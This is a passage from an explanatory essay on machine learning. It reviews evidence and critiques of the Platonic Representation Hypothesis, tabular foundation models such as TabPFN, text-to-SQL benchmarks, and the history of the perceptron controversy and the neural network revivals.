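Their main evidence is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Take n pictures with captions. For each picture, find the k other pictures that the image network puts closest to it, and for its caption, the k other captions that the language model puts closest. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

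score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖ(picture i) ∩ Nₖ(caption i)| / k

Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2:

| Item | Nearest two by picture | Nearest two by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | mug, plate | mug, plate | 2 of 2 |
| mug | cup, plate | cup, plate | 2 of 2 |
| plate | frisbee, cup | cup, mug | 1 of 2 |
| frisbee | plate, cup | dog, plate | 1 of 2 |
| dog | frisbee, cup | frisbee, plate | 1 of 2 |

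The plate looks like a frisbee, but people write about frisbees and dogs together. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.7, which is less impressive than it sounds because two unrelated networks would score k / (n − 1) = 0.5 on average.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10, which gives a chance score of about 0.01. They compared every layer of each image network with every layer of each language model and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, up to 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 out of 1 means strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

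### From a thousand items to 15 million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They mainly compared DINOv2, an image network trained without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA. The score for the ten nearest neighbours was 0.135 among 1,024 items and 0.008 among 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

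A sparse collection exaggerates the agreement between networks because each item has few possible neighbours. In the five-item example, the dog's nearest neighbour is the frisbee in both lists only because there is no cat or wolf. With a million items, the nearest neighbours are much closer to the original, and the two networks may select different but sensible ones. For a photograph of a car, the image network may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same model of car.

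When Koepke and colleagues kept k, the number of neighbours, at 1% of the collection, the score did not fall as the collection grew. In a collection of 15 million, k is 150,000. Two networks can share many of these neighbours just by placing cups near other tableware, however they arrange individual cups. In a large collection, the networks therefore still agree on broad categories but no longer on the closest matches.

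Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that looking for ten neighbours in a larger collection is a stricter test, so some of the fall comes from the collection's size. They measured this effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Each time the set doubled, the score fell by about a third for a typical pairing of an image network with a language model, and by about 14% for a typical pair of image networks. It hardly changed for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. Agreement between image networks is therefore less stable than Koepke and colleagues' results suggest, but it still falls much less than agreement between images and text.

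The score also falls when each picture has several captions. Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 11 generated captions per photograph and another with 12 generated pictures per caption. In the second, a picture's nearest neighbour is often another picture made from the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour belongs to a different picture. The score fell even when they counted any picture or caption from the right source as a match. They treat this as a flaw in the score, which can't distinguish real disagreement from one data type having more items. The drop also means the original results depended partly on giving each picture exactly one caption.

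Koepke and colleagues tested whether the scores were low because captions leave out most of what a picture shows. They had Google's Gemini describe ImageNet photographs in up to 500 words, then compared how each network ranked all pairs of items by distance. Longer descriptions raised the correlation between images and text, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words, when it was only 51–58% of the correlation between image networks. When they averaged each category into a single vector, the correlation between images and text was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks.

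They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organize the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion poorly, because within single categories, agreement between images and text reached 77–85% of the level for image networks, a larger share than for the ranking as a whole.

### Do better language models still align better?

The hypothesis also predicts that alignment will keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items. Alignment levelled off among the recent models when they measured ability by questions on science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic. The trend partly continued when they used the measures that Huh and colleagues had relied on more, such as predicting text.

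The captions may explain some of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compared 21 language models on several sets of captions. The correlation between general knowledge and alignment was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with detailed descriptions that people wrote for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clean, informative captions seem to matter more than long ones. Arithmetic ability did not correlate significantly with alignment.

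With good captions, some pairs of separately trained networks scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP's own image and text vectors, which OpenAI trained to match. Networks trained on the same data type scored about 0.5. But these tests again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they can't show whether better language models also agree more with image networks on details.

Alignment also depends on the choice of pictures. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, ranked the Wikipedia pictures by how similarly four image networks represented them. Alignment with language models was up to twice as high on the pictures with the most agreement as on the others. The researchers have not yet identified what those pictures have in common.

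### Correcting for chance

Larger networks can score higher without being more alike. With longer vectors and a limited number of items, some measures find more similarity by accident. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, which raises the highest score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling the captions, so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeating the whole calculation. If τ is a score that shuffled captions exceed only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

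max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

For example, if the original score s is 0.40 and τ is 0.35, the corrected score is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 0.08.

After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a global measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. For the nearest-neighbour score, which is a local measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues had already found only a weak trend with CKA, and argued that the exact similarity between things as different as an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

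Koepke and colleagues argue instead that the local neighbourhoods are really broad categories, since ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about 1% of the collection. They think the local agreement that remained and the global agreement that disappeared both reflect the same coarse overlap. This explains why the local score falls sharply in a denser collection. Gröger and colleagues did not test one.

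Some global agreement may also remain. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connects all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links. Larger networks share more of these links, even after the correction for chance, but the trend weakens as the test requires link lengths to match more closely. The paper counts the shared links as global convergence on which items are related. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of them join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeats the local test.

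Shi and colleagues also showed that the correction itself can remove a global trend. When they chose a layer in advance instead of searching for the best match, corrected CKA still tended to rise with the size of the language model in all four model families they tested. But in one family, another standard way of preparing the vectors reversed the trend. Because the results depend so much on the method, global convergence remains an open question.

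### Translating between networks

If two networks represent the world in the same way, it should be easy to translate between them. Huh and colleagues cite experiments in which a single learned matrix converted an image network's vectors into input for a language model, which could then caption pictures and answer questions about them. Other researchers found a rough linear match between sound networks and language models. These results are good evidence that the networks hold related information in an accessible form. But researchers fit such a matrix to paired examples, and it can stretch some directions and flatten others, so items that are similar in one network need not be similar in the other.

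Translating without paired examples is a harder test. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text encoders, networks that turn a passage into one vector. Their system, vec2vec, converts vectors from two encoders into a shared space and back. It learns from about a million passages for each encoder, with no passage in both sets. Training pursues several goals at once:

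- a second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones
- translating a vector there and back should return the original
- passages that were similar before translation should stay similar

When vectors were translated between five text encoders, the translation was closer to the correct vector than to any of the other 8,191 candidates 82–100% of the time. This is also a security risk, because someone who steals a database of vectors can translate them into the space of a familiar encoder and recover part of the text. For some pairs of encoders, Jha and colleagues extracted information from as many as 80% of a sample of emails.

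Jha and colleagues' results are strong evidence that text encoders share content, but they provide little evidence about images. Their conjecture covers only networks trained on the same type of data with the same objective. When they translated to or from CLIP, using its vectors for text rather than pictures, the success rate ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several runs.

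In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match pictures with words directly. For each category, such as cats, they separately averaged an image network's vectors for pictures and a language model's vectors for descriptions. Let Xᵢⱼ be the similarity between categories i and j in pictures, and Yᵢⱼ the similarity in text. Cats should be closer to dogs than to aeroplanes in both. The task is to find the matching π that makes Xᵢⱼ as close as possible to Yπ(i)π(j) over all pairs. Even ten categories allow 3,628,800 matchings, so the researchers also had to develop a better search method.

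In one study, researchers could match pictures and words better than chance for many sets of categories without using captions. The accuracy depended heavily on the categories, and they developed a way to select sets that were likely to work. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings and don't scale to real-world data. The method also averages away differences within a category, such as those between individual cats, so a successful match shows only that networks trained without shared data have representations with a similar coarse structure.

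### Features that respond to words and pictures

Researchers have also looked for single concepts inside networks. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found a unit in CLIP that responded to photographs of spiders, to pictures of the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Merging a word with the thing it names can cause mistakes. When the researchers stuck a paper label saying "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

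In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found millions of features in a Claude model, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to text about the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had used only text to find the features. Having one internal pattern for the bridge in both text and images is close to common content in the full sense. However, CLIP and Claude both learned from text and images together, so these examples don't show that separate networks would arrive at the same features. Huh and colleagues cite units that respond to the same patterns across many separately trained networks, but these were all image networks.

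### What is a representation about?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. "Overwhelming" is too strong for images and text, given the results on large collections. The lack of consensus would remain even if every alignment score were 1.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlation can't determine what a representation is about. They draw on a problem that Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever somebody sees a dog, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. If the pattern is about whatever causes it, it means "dog or horse in poor light", and it isn't mistaken when the horse causes it. The pattern also correlates with the light the dog reflects and with the image on the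 retina, and correlation gives no reason to choose the dog over any of these.

Comparing two networks does not remove the problem, because both may respond to the same misleading cue. In the five-item example, the similarities alone also don't determine which item is the cup. If somebody swapped the captions of the cup and the mug, every list of neighbours would stay the same and the score would still be 0.7.

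Many philosophers answer Fodor by appealing to function. On this view, a pattern is about dogs if its function is to help the animal or machine deal with dogs, and it is an error when a horse triggers it. Some versions require a history of evolution, which no neural network has. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning from success and failure can also give a pattern its function. They recommend studying how the rest of a network uses a pattern, instead of only measuring what the pattern correlates with.

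Their criticism applies mainly to the claim that networks are discovering the structure of reality itself. Huh and colleagues' more modest claim, that networks converge on a shared statistical model, does not need a theory of meaning. Some experiments already provide the kind of evidence that Landau and Keren want. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. The rest of the network therefore uses the feature to produce text about the bridge, so the feature does more than correlate with it.

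## Can one representation also serve tables, databases and graphs?

A common representation is harder to build for tables than for photographs and their captions, which at least describe the same scene. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that a word means much the same in every document, while the same value can mean entirely different things in two tables. The number 40, for example, might be an age, a price or a shoe size.

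Reordering the rows of a customer list changes nothing, and reordering its columns seldom does, but reordering the words of a sentence usually changes its meaning. What a number means depends on its unit, so 4,000 cents is the same price as 40 euros. Keys, the numbers that link one table to another, have to match exactly. Customers 110 and 111 aren't similar just because their numbers are close, which makes keys hard to handle for a method that gives similar things similar vectors.

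### Total spent by customers in Lyon

Suppose that a shop keeps a table of customers and a table of orders:

| id | name | city |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Ann | Lyon |
| 110 | Ben | Paris |
| 111 | Chloe | Lyon |

| order | customer | amount (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 40 |
| 2 | 110 | 25 |
| 3 | 111 | 60 |
| 4 | 101 | 15 |

The shop wants to know the total spent by customers in Lyon, which is 40 + 60 + 15 = 115 euros.

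A language model can easily read these seven rows as text, find the two customers in Lyon and add up their three orders. But a million orders would take about ten million tokens, and missing a single row would make the total wrong.

We could instead turn each row into an embedding. A search for "Lyon" would then find Ann and Chloe, and probably also a customer whose city was mistyped as "Lyonn". But "Lyon" doesn't appear in the orders table, the embeddings of "customer 110" and "customer 111" are likely to be very similar, and a similarity search doesn't add anything up.

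In a graph, each customer and each order becomes a node, and a link joins each order to its customer, much as in RDF. The links replace the keys, so a model cannot confuse 110 with 111. A graph neural network updates each node's vector by combining it with the vectors of its neighbours. If it averages the neighbours, as many do, Ann's node receives 27.50 instead of the total, 55. The network is better suited to predicting whether Ann will order again than to adding up her orders.

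The last option is to leave the data where it is and send the database a query in SQL, the standard query language:

```
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer = c.id
WHERE c.city = 'Lyon';
```

The database returns exactly 115 however the rows are arranged, and it can be just as exact with millions of rows. But it would leave out the customer whose city is spelled "Lyonn", and if somebody had entered Ann's second order in cents, as 1,500, it would return 1,600.

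### From decision trees to table transformers

Many questions about tables call for a prediction, such as which customers will leave, which a query can't look up. For about 20 years the best method was usually gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts rows by a series of tests on single columns, such as whether a customer spent more than 50 euros. Boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. If the first tree predicts that Ann will spend 50 euros next year and the right answer is 70, the second tree learns to predict the missing 20. A column's units hardly matter, because switching from euros to cents only changes the test from 50 to 5,000.

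*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) traced part of the trees' advantage to this use of single columns. Neural networks overtook the trees when each column was replaced with a random mixture of all the columns. Such mixing destroys the individual meaning of columns such as age and weight.

Neural networks have since caught up. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. The best networks equalled or beat boosted trees when several tuned versions of each model were combined. On small tables, pretrained models did best even without tuning.

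One of those pretrained models was TabPFN, a transformer that Hollmann and colleagues trained on about 100 million artificial tables. For each table, a program generated a random network of causes and effects, calculated each variable from its causes with some noise, and used some of the variables as columns. It then hid part of one column, and TabPFN learned to fill in the missing values. A shop could give TabPFN a table of past and current customers, with a column that shows whether each past customer left or stayed and is blank for current ones. TabPFN fills in the blanks in one pass, without changing its weights.

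In TabPFN, each cell attends to the other cells in its row and then to those in its column, so the order of rows and columns makes no difference. This also saves computation. A table with 1,000 rows and 10 columns requires about 10 million comparisons, while attention among all 10,000 cells would require 100 million. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning.

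*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a successor that accepts a million rows. In November 2026, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest score yet on TabArena, which rates models with the Elo system used in chess. Kumo Tabular-L scored 1,962, though its lead over its closest rival, LimiX-2, was within the margin of error. The best tuned trees and older networks scored more than 300 points lower, so Kumo should beat them in about 85% of comparisons. Kumo rescales every column, so it makes no difference whether prices are in euros or cents. Column order can affect its predictions, so it averages 16 predictions, each made with the columns in a different order.

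*Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets and found that pretrained table models were significantly better than older methods on half of them and level on another 20%. They did worse on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on predictions for new groups, such as the patients of a hospital that isn't in the training data. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes TabPFN, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Kumo Tabular-L now leads this benchmark too, but its lowest rankings are still on the same two kinds of data.

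The results favour learned vectors over methods that need tuning for each table. However, people designed TabPFN's attention specifically for tables and wrote the program that generates the artificial causes and effects. Both build in human knowledge of the kind Sutton expects to become unnecessary.

### Linked tables and graphs

TabPFN takes one table, but most businesses keep their data in many linked tables. *Relational Transformer* (2025) introduced a network with 22 million weights that attends along rows, columns and the links between tables. It made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a customer would leave, on databases it hadn't been trained on. On average, it scored 93% as high as models trained on those databases, compared with 84% for a language model with 27 billion weights. This suggests that a design that follows the structure of the data can make up for a much smaller size.

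A simpler approach is to flatten the database into one table before making the prediction. Ann's row would then include the number of her orders, 2, and their total, 55. Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026) did this with TabPFN in *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*. Their method ranked first among the models on 21 prediction tasks, ahead of networks designed for graphs. They work for TabPFN's maker and built the benchmark, but they reran every competing method under the same rules.

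Earlier comparisons were often unfair. Some methods, including the Relational Transformer, could use information that arrived after the official cut-off date. Without it, one model's score fell by more than ten percentage points on two tasks from one database. In another benchmark, the boosted trees had received only missing values as input and therefore scored 50%, the same as guessing.

Flattening gives some support to the neuro-symbolic position, because ordinary database operations match the keys and add up the orders exactly before the network makes its prediction.

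### Tables as text

Language models can also take in tables as text, but the text has to put the cells in some order. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, measured how much this matters. They wrote out tables of 256 cells either row by row or column by column and asked questions such as "What is Bob's salary?" The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was with the column-by-column version:

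| Model | 64 rows, 4 columns | 16 rows, 16 columns | 4 rows, 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
| Qwen 3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

When Qwen Coder read the widest tables row by row, it answered from the right row 69% of the time but from the right column only 4%. In that order, the values in a row were next to each other but far from their column headings.

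These models are small, but *The Power of Order* (2026) found that leading commercial models are also sensitive to the order of rows and columns. In *RoTA* (2026), a language model that also received the table as a graph answered 65.4% of questions correctly. Shuffling both the rows and the columns in the text version of the table reduced this to 57.3%, even though the graph stayed the same. A picture of the table preserves the layout, but Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *InterTab* that multimodal models usually encode the picture once, before they start reasoning. Their own model is trained to crop the picture to the relevant rows and columns while it reasons.

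Reading a table is also easier than learning from it. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave tables to Claude Opus 4.6 without letting it use tools. They excluded some well-known datasets because Claude had memorized the answers. When one of up to 60 columns contained the answer, Claude found and copied it almost perfectly. When it had to predict the answer from the other columns, it was the only one of nine methods that got worse as the number of columns grew. With 16 or more columns, it usually did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time did not help.

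The test put Claude at somewhat of a disadvantage. A language model's main advantage is its general knowledge of things like age and weight, but each column was a random mixture of the original ones and no longer represented anything of that kind. *The Illusion of Replacement* reports that language models predict best relative to other methods when very few rows have known answers, and that boosted trees overtake them as the number of such rows grows.

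### One architecture or one trained model?

Transformers work well on text, photographs and tables if engineers adapt the attention mechanism to each. This suggests that one architecture can serve all three, but it doesn't show that one trained model can handle both tables and photographs.

*Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN-3 on pictures presented as tables, with one row per picture and one column per pixel value. Given 2,000 examples of each handwritten digit, the model correctly identified 98.6% of new ones, slightly worse than a convolutional network trained on the same pictures but better than boosted trees. On small photographs of 100 kinds of objects, with 100 examples of each, it got only 11.2% right, compared with 1% for random guessing.

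TabPFN-3 could use only about half of the 12,288 values in each photograph. Compressing the photographs so that it could use all the values added just two percentage points. Nakerst and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that the model had no built-in knowledge about space. Ignoring the order of columns helps with a customer table, but with a photograph it discards information about which pixels are next to each other.

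When a table includes photographs, engineers usually add a separate image network. Kumo Tabular uses one that turns each picture into a vector, which a further step reduces to 30 numbers. *MulTaBench* (2026) points out that a fixed image network summarizes a chest X-ray the same way whether the task is to diagnose pneumonia or find a broken rib, although the best short summary differs between the two. Adjusting the image or text network to the task improved predictions significantly on 37 of the benchmark's 40 datasets. The researchers had chosen those datasets partly because adjustment helped, but it also helped on average across all 56 datasets in earlier benchmarks of tables with text. This supports pluralism, although here a network learns each of the representations.

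### Letting the database answer

To answer questions about facts already in a database, a language model usually writes an SQL query and the database runs it. The model has to interpret the question and the layout of the tables, but it doesn't have to read millions of rows or do the arithmetic.

Researchers usually measure success by execution accuracy, which *EntSQL* (2026) defines as the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as a reference query. The best-known realistic test is Spider 2.0, which uses databases from business applications. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* (2026) cites early scores of 17–21%, compared with 91% on the original, simpler Spider. By May 2026, the best system had scored 96.70% on the 547 questions in the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0, according to *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over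 Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026).

Some of this progress comes from better models, and some from better descriptions of the databases. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports 94.15% for the QUVI system, compared with 23–31% for agents that saw only the names and layout of the tables. QUVI has a "semantic layer", a file that defines each table, the quantities one can calculate from it and how it joins to other tables. The model first writes a simplified query in these terms, a conventional program translates it into SQL, and the model uses the result to write the final query (*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, 2026). QUVI also used a newer language model than the other agents, so the semantic layer accounts for only part of the gap.

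High scores on one benchmark don't guarantee success on another company's data. Three systems that scored 63–73% on Spider 2.0 scored 27–37% on a new benchmark with more deeply nested company data, though the two tests measured accuracy differently. Systems typically struggle with complicated layouts, joins across several tables and ambiguous questions. *PolySQL* (2026) found that 16 older models were about 10% less accurate in the versions of SQL that large companies use than in SQLite, a simpler one.

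The most dangerous wrong queries run normally and return a plausible number. If Ann has two addresses in Lyon, for example, joining a table of addresses to the orders would count her 55 euros twice and give a total of 170. The model may also have no information about whether "spent" includes cancelled orders or sales tax. *GROUND* (2026) points out that the standard benchmarks don't specifically test whether a query follows a company's approved definitions.

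Even the reference answers can be debatable. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Spider 2.0 started with one reference query per question, then found that many questions had several valid queries that returned different correct results.

This approach is good evidence for the neuro-symbolic position, because the network interprets the question and a symbolic system gives an exact answer. The semantic layer also supports McCarthy's case for explicit knowledge. If the shop decides that "spent" should exclude cancelled orders, somebody can change that one definition, and every later query that uses it will exclude them without retraining.

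## Why researchers changed sides

Neural networks lost support in the 1960s, regained it in the 1980s and took over after 2012, for a different mix of reasons each time. Researchers choosing between symbols and networks in the 1960s or 1980s had much less evidence than a company that can now test a language model and a database on its own questions and keep whatever works. The researchers were also competing for grants, computers and students.

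### What Minsky and Papert proved

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first large perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark 1. It had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" that each received signals from at most 40 sensors, and eight output units. Training could change only the connections to the output units.

An output unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the sum is greater than a threshold θ. A single unit with two inputs can't compute "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. It would have to meet four conditions:

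- neither input on, output off: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first input on, output on: w₁ > θ
- only the second input on, output on: w₂ > θ
- both inputs on, output off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The second and third conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition.

One extra unit solves the problem by switching on only when both inputs are on and then subtracting 2 from the sum. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the output is correct in all four cases. Network researchers knew this years before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969.

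The book's main theorems are about what a perceptron can do with larger pictures when each association unit takes input from only a small part of the picture. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can't determine whether the number of black squares is odd or even unless at least one unit takes input from the whole picture. A perceptron can determine whether a figure is all in one piece only if its units take input from more and more squares as the picture grows.

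The simplest of these proofs uses a long figure in two pieces. Changing its left end joins the pieces, and so does changing its right end, but changing both ends leaves two pieces again. No unit receives input from both ends. Let L, M and R be the contributions of the units that receive input from the left end, the middle and the right end, and suppose the perceptron outputs "connected" when L + M + R > 0. It can classify the first three figures correctly only if changing the left end increases L and changing the right end increases R. Changing both ends therefore makes the sum even larger, and the perceptron wrongly outputs "connected".

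Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't do these things at a glance either. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or an even number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception.

### What people said they had proved

These theorems cover networks with one layer of learned connections. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending them to more layers would be "sterile", and they called it an important problem to find out whether this was right. Yet many people took the book as proof that all neural networks were a dead end. In a 1988 study, DARPA, the US military's research agency, explained that it had largely abandoned networks after Minsky and Papert showed that the perceptron couldn't compute exclusive or.

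By Olazaran's chronology, most neural network researchers had left the field before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, which doesn't fit the account that the book drove them away. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to signal processing for antennas and telephones. A group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to symbolic robotics when the money for its network machine ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt continued, but his main supporter, the Office of Naval Research, had only about $40,000 to $50,000 for a project. DARPA, then called ARPA, could pay hundreds of thousands or millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to raise more money well before the book appeared. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

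The military paid for both camps. According to Communications of the ACM, the same naval office funded Rosenblatt's laboratory and, along with the Air Force, Minsky's early work. The size of the grants made more difference to the outcome than their source. Symbolic researchers at the centres ARPA funded also had the best access to digital computers, which were improving quickly, while the early network machines were largely analog.

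Rivalry also contributed to these changes. Papert admits in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that there was "some hostility" behind the research for *Perceptrons*, his book with Marvin Minsky. He says the book was partly driven by seeing money and effort go into what he considered misguided practical uses of networks. But he says more than half of it is about what perceptrons can do. He blames the way people read it on a habit in AI of looking for one mechanism that explains all intelligence, which left no room for one that is good at some tasks and bad at others.

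Olazaran concludes that Minsky and Papert's theorems were not compelling in themselves, and that the two won the dispute because they had stronger allies. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) repeats the argument. He is right that the theorems did not justify giving up on all networks. But he goes too far when he treats technical superiority as only a result of winning such disputes. By his own account, nobody in the 1960s had a good way to train networks with several layers, so funders had a sound reason to prefer programs that already worked.

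### Could networks have succeeded earlier?

Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* also gives the technical explanation that neural networks died out because researchers couldn't make them larger, and came back once backpropagation made this possible. In the comments on the essay, Liu argued that the computers of the time were good enough. TD-Gammon, a network that became famous in the 1990s for teaching itself backgammon, took about 2 × 10¹³ calculations to train. Liu estimated that in 1970, hardware costing $10,000 could have done this in about a day.

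This price is much too low. The CDC 7600, the fastest computer of the time, cost about $5 million and managed roughly 10 million calculations a second in practice, so it would have needed more than three weeks. Liu's other suggestion, a special machine that updated 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second, is more plausible and would have finished in about two days. A computer engineer objected that a network has to read every weight to produce an answer, while an ordinary program can reuse the same small circuit, which mattered a great deal when circuits were expensive. Training such a network around 1970 would therefore have been possible for a rich laboratory, but hard to justify.

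The more serious obstacle was that researchers didn't have backpropagation. Paul Werbos described how to apply it to neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it had little influence until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986. This delay is better evidence for a social explanation than anything in the original dispute, because so few people were still working on networks that hardly anyone could see what the method was good for.

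### The revival of the 1980s

Papert was surprised by how suddenly people began to describe AI as a divided field. In late 1985 he attended a planning meeting for an issue of the journal *Daedalus* on AI. He knew then that research on connectionism was growing, but he writes that he would not have believed a prediction that it would soon reach the *New York Times Book Review* and dominate discussions of AI. He retells the history as a version of Snow White in which two sister sciences live happily together until Lord DARPA arrives with his fortune, and the jealous sister, symbolic AI, sends Minsky and Papert to kill the other.

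Papert rejected the idea that faster computers revived neural networks, because the best-known new networks ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He credited culture instead, including the prestige of brain science, public excitement about supercomputers and a general turn away from strict rationalism. His argument does not account for the new learning algorithm, without which nobody could have trained those networks in 1970. He also wrongly doubted that networks would work on a realistic scale, citing one that needed 2,232 training steps to learn exclusive or, which has only four cases.

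Neural network research grew quickly before large grants arrived. According to Olazaran, a 1985 meeting had 60 participants, and conferences in 1987 and 1988 had 1,500 and 2,200. DARPA started a study of the field in October 1987. The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months. Funding therefore helps to explain the decline of neural networks in the 1960s better than it explains their revival.

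Most of the growth in connectionism came from outside symbolic AI. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere surveyed 700 neural network researchers in 1990 and found that three quarters had entered the field since 1984. About 34% came from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences and 18% from computer science, but only 5% from psychology and cognitive science. Some of the computer scientists may have switched from symbolic AI.

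Widrow changed sides twice. At a conference in Utah in 1986, a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963. Nobody there knew him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself. He soon returned to neural networks and directed DARPA's study of them.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave another explanation in the same issue of *Daedalus*. In *Making a Mind Versus Modelling the Brain*, they argued that Western philosophers had long assumed that to understand something is to have a theory of it. This made symbolic AI seem like common sense, they said, and people gave it the benefit of the doubt until it failed to formalize everyday knowledge. Hubert was not a neutral observer, since he had been attacking symbolic AI since the 1960s. But the brothers also had reservations about neural networks. They thought a network might generalize as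 people do only if it had human needs and a human-like body, because these determine which things seem similar to us.

### A quarrel among the unifiers

In the 1990s, researchers who wanted to combine the two approaches disagreed about how. Some wanted a single network that could handle symbols by itself. In 1993 Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde designed one that used timing. To represent "John gave Mary the book", the unit for John fired in step with the unit for the giver, and the unit for Mary in step with the unit for the recipient. The network could then infer that Mary owned the book. But it could distinguish only a limited number of people and things at once, because each needed its own moment in the firing cycle.

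Others preferred hybrids. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik wrote experts' knowledge as rules, used them to set a network's starting weights, and then corrected the weights by training on examples. The method drew on existing knowledge, but somebody had to supply the rules. Neither side won, and Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, still find numerous ways to build hybrids.

Many researchers in machine learning left neural networks for other statistical methods. One of the most popular was the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples by the widest possible gap. It was easier to train than a neural network and often worked better on the small datasets of the time.

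### The image contest of 2012

The ImageNet contest of 2012 is perhaps the strongest evidence that results changed researchers' minds. Each team received 1.2 million photographs labelled with 1,000 kinds of object. The organizers kept the labels of the test pictures secret, and a program made an error if none of its five guesses for a picture was right. The winner in 2011 had an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012 the neural network that Alex Krizhevsky built with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton had an error rate of 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training pictures, while the second-best team's was 26.2%. Within two years almost every team was using a similar network.

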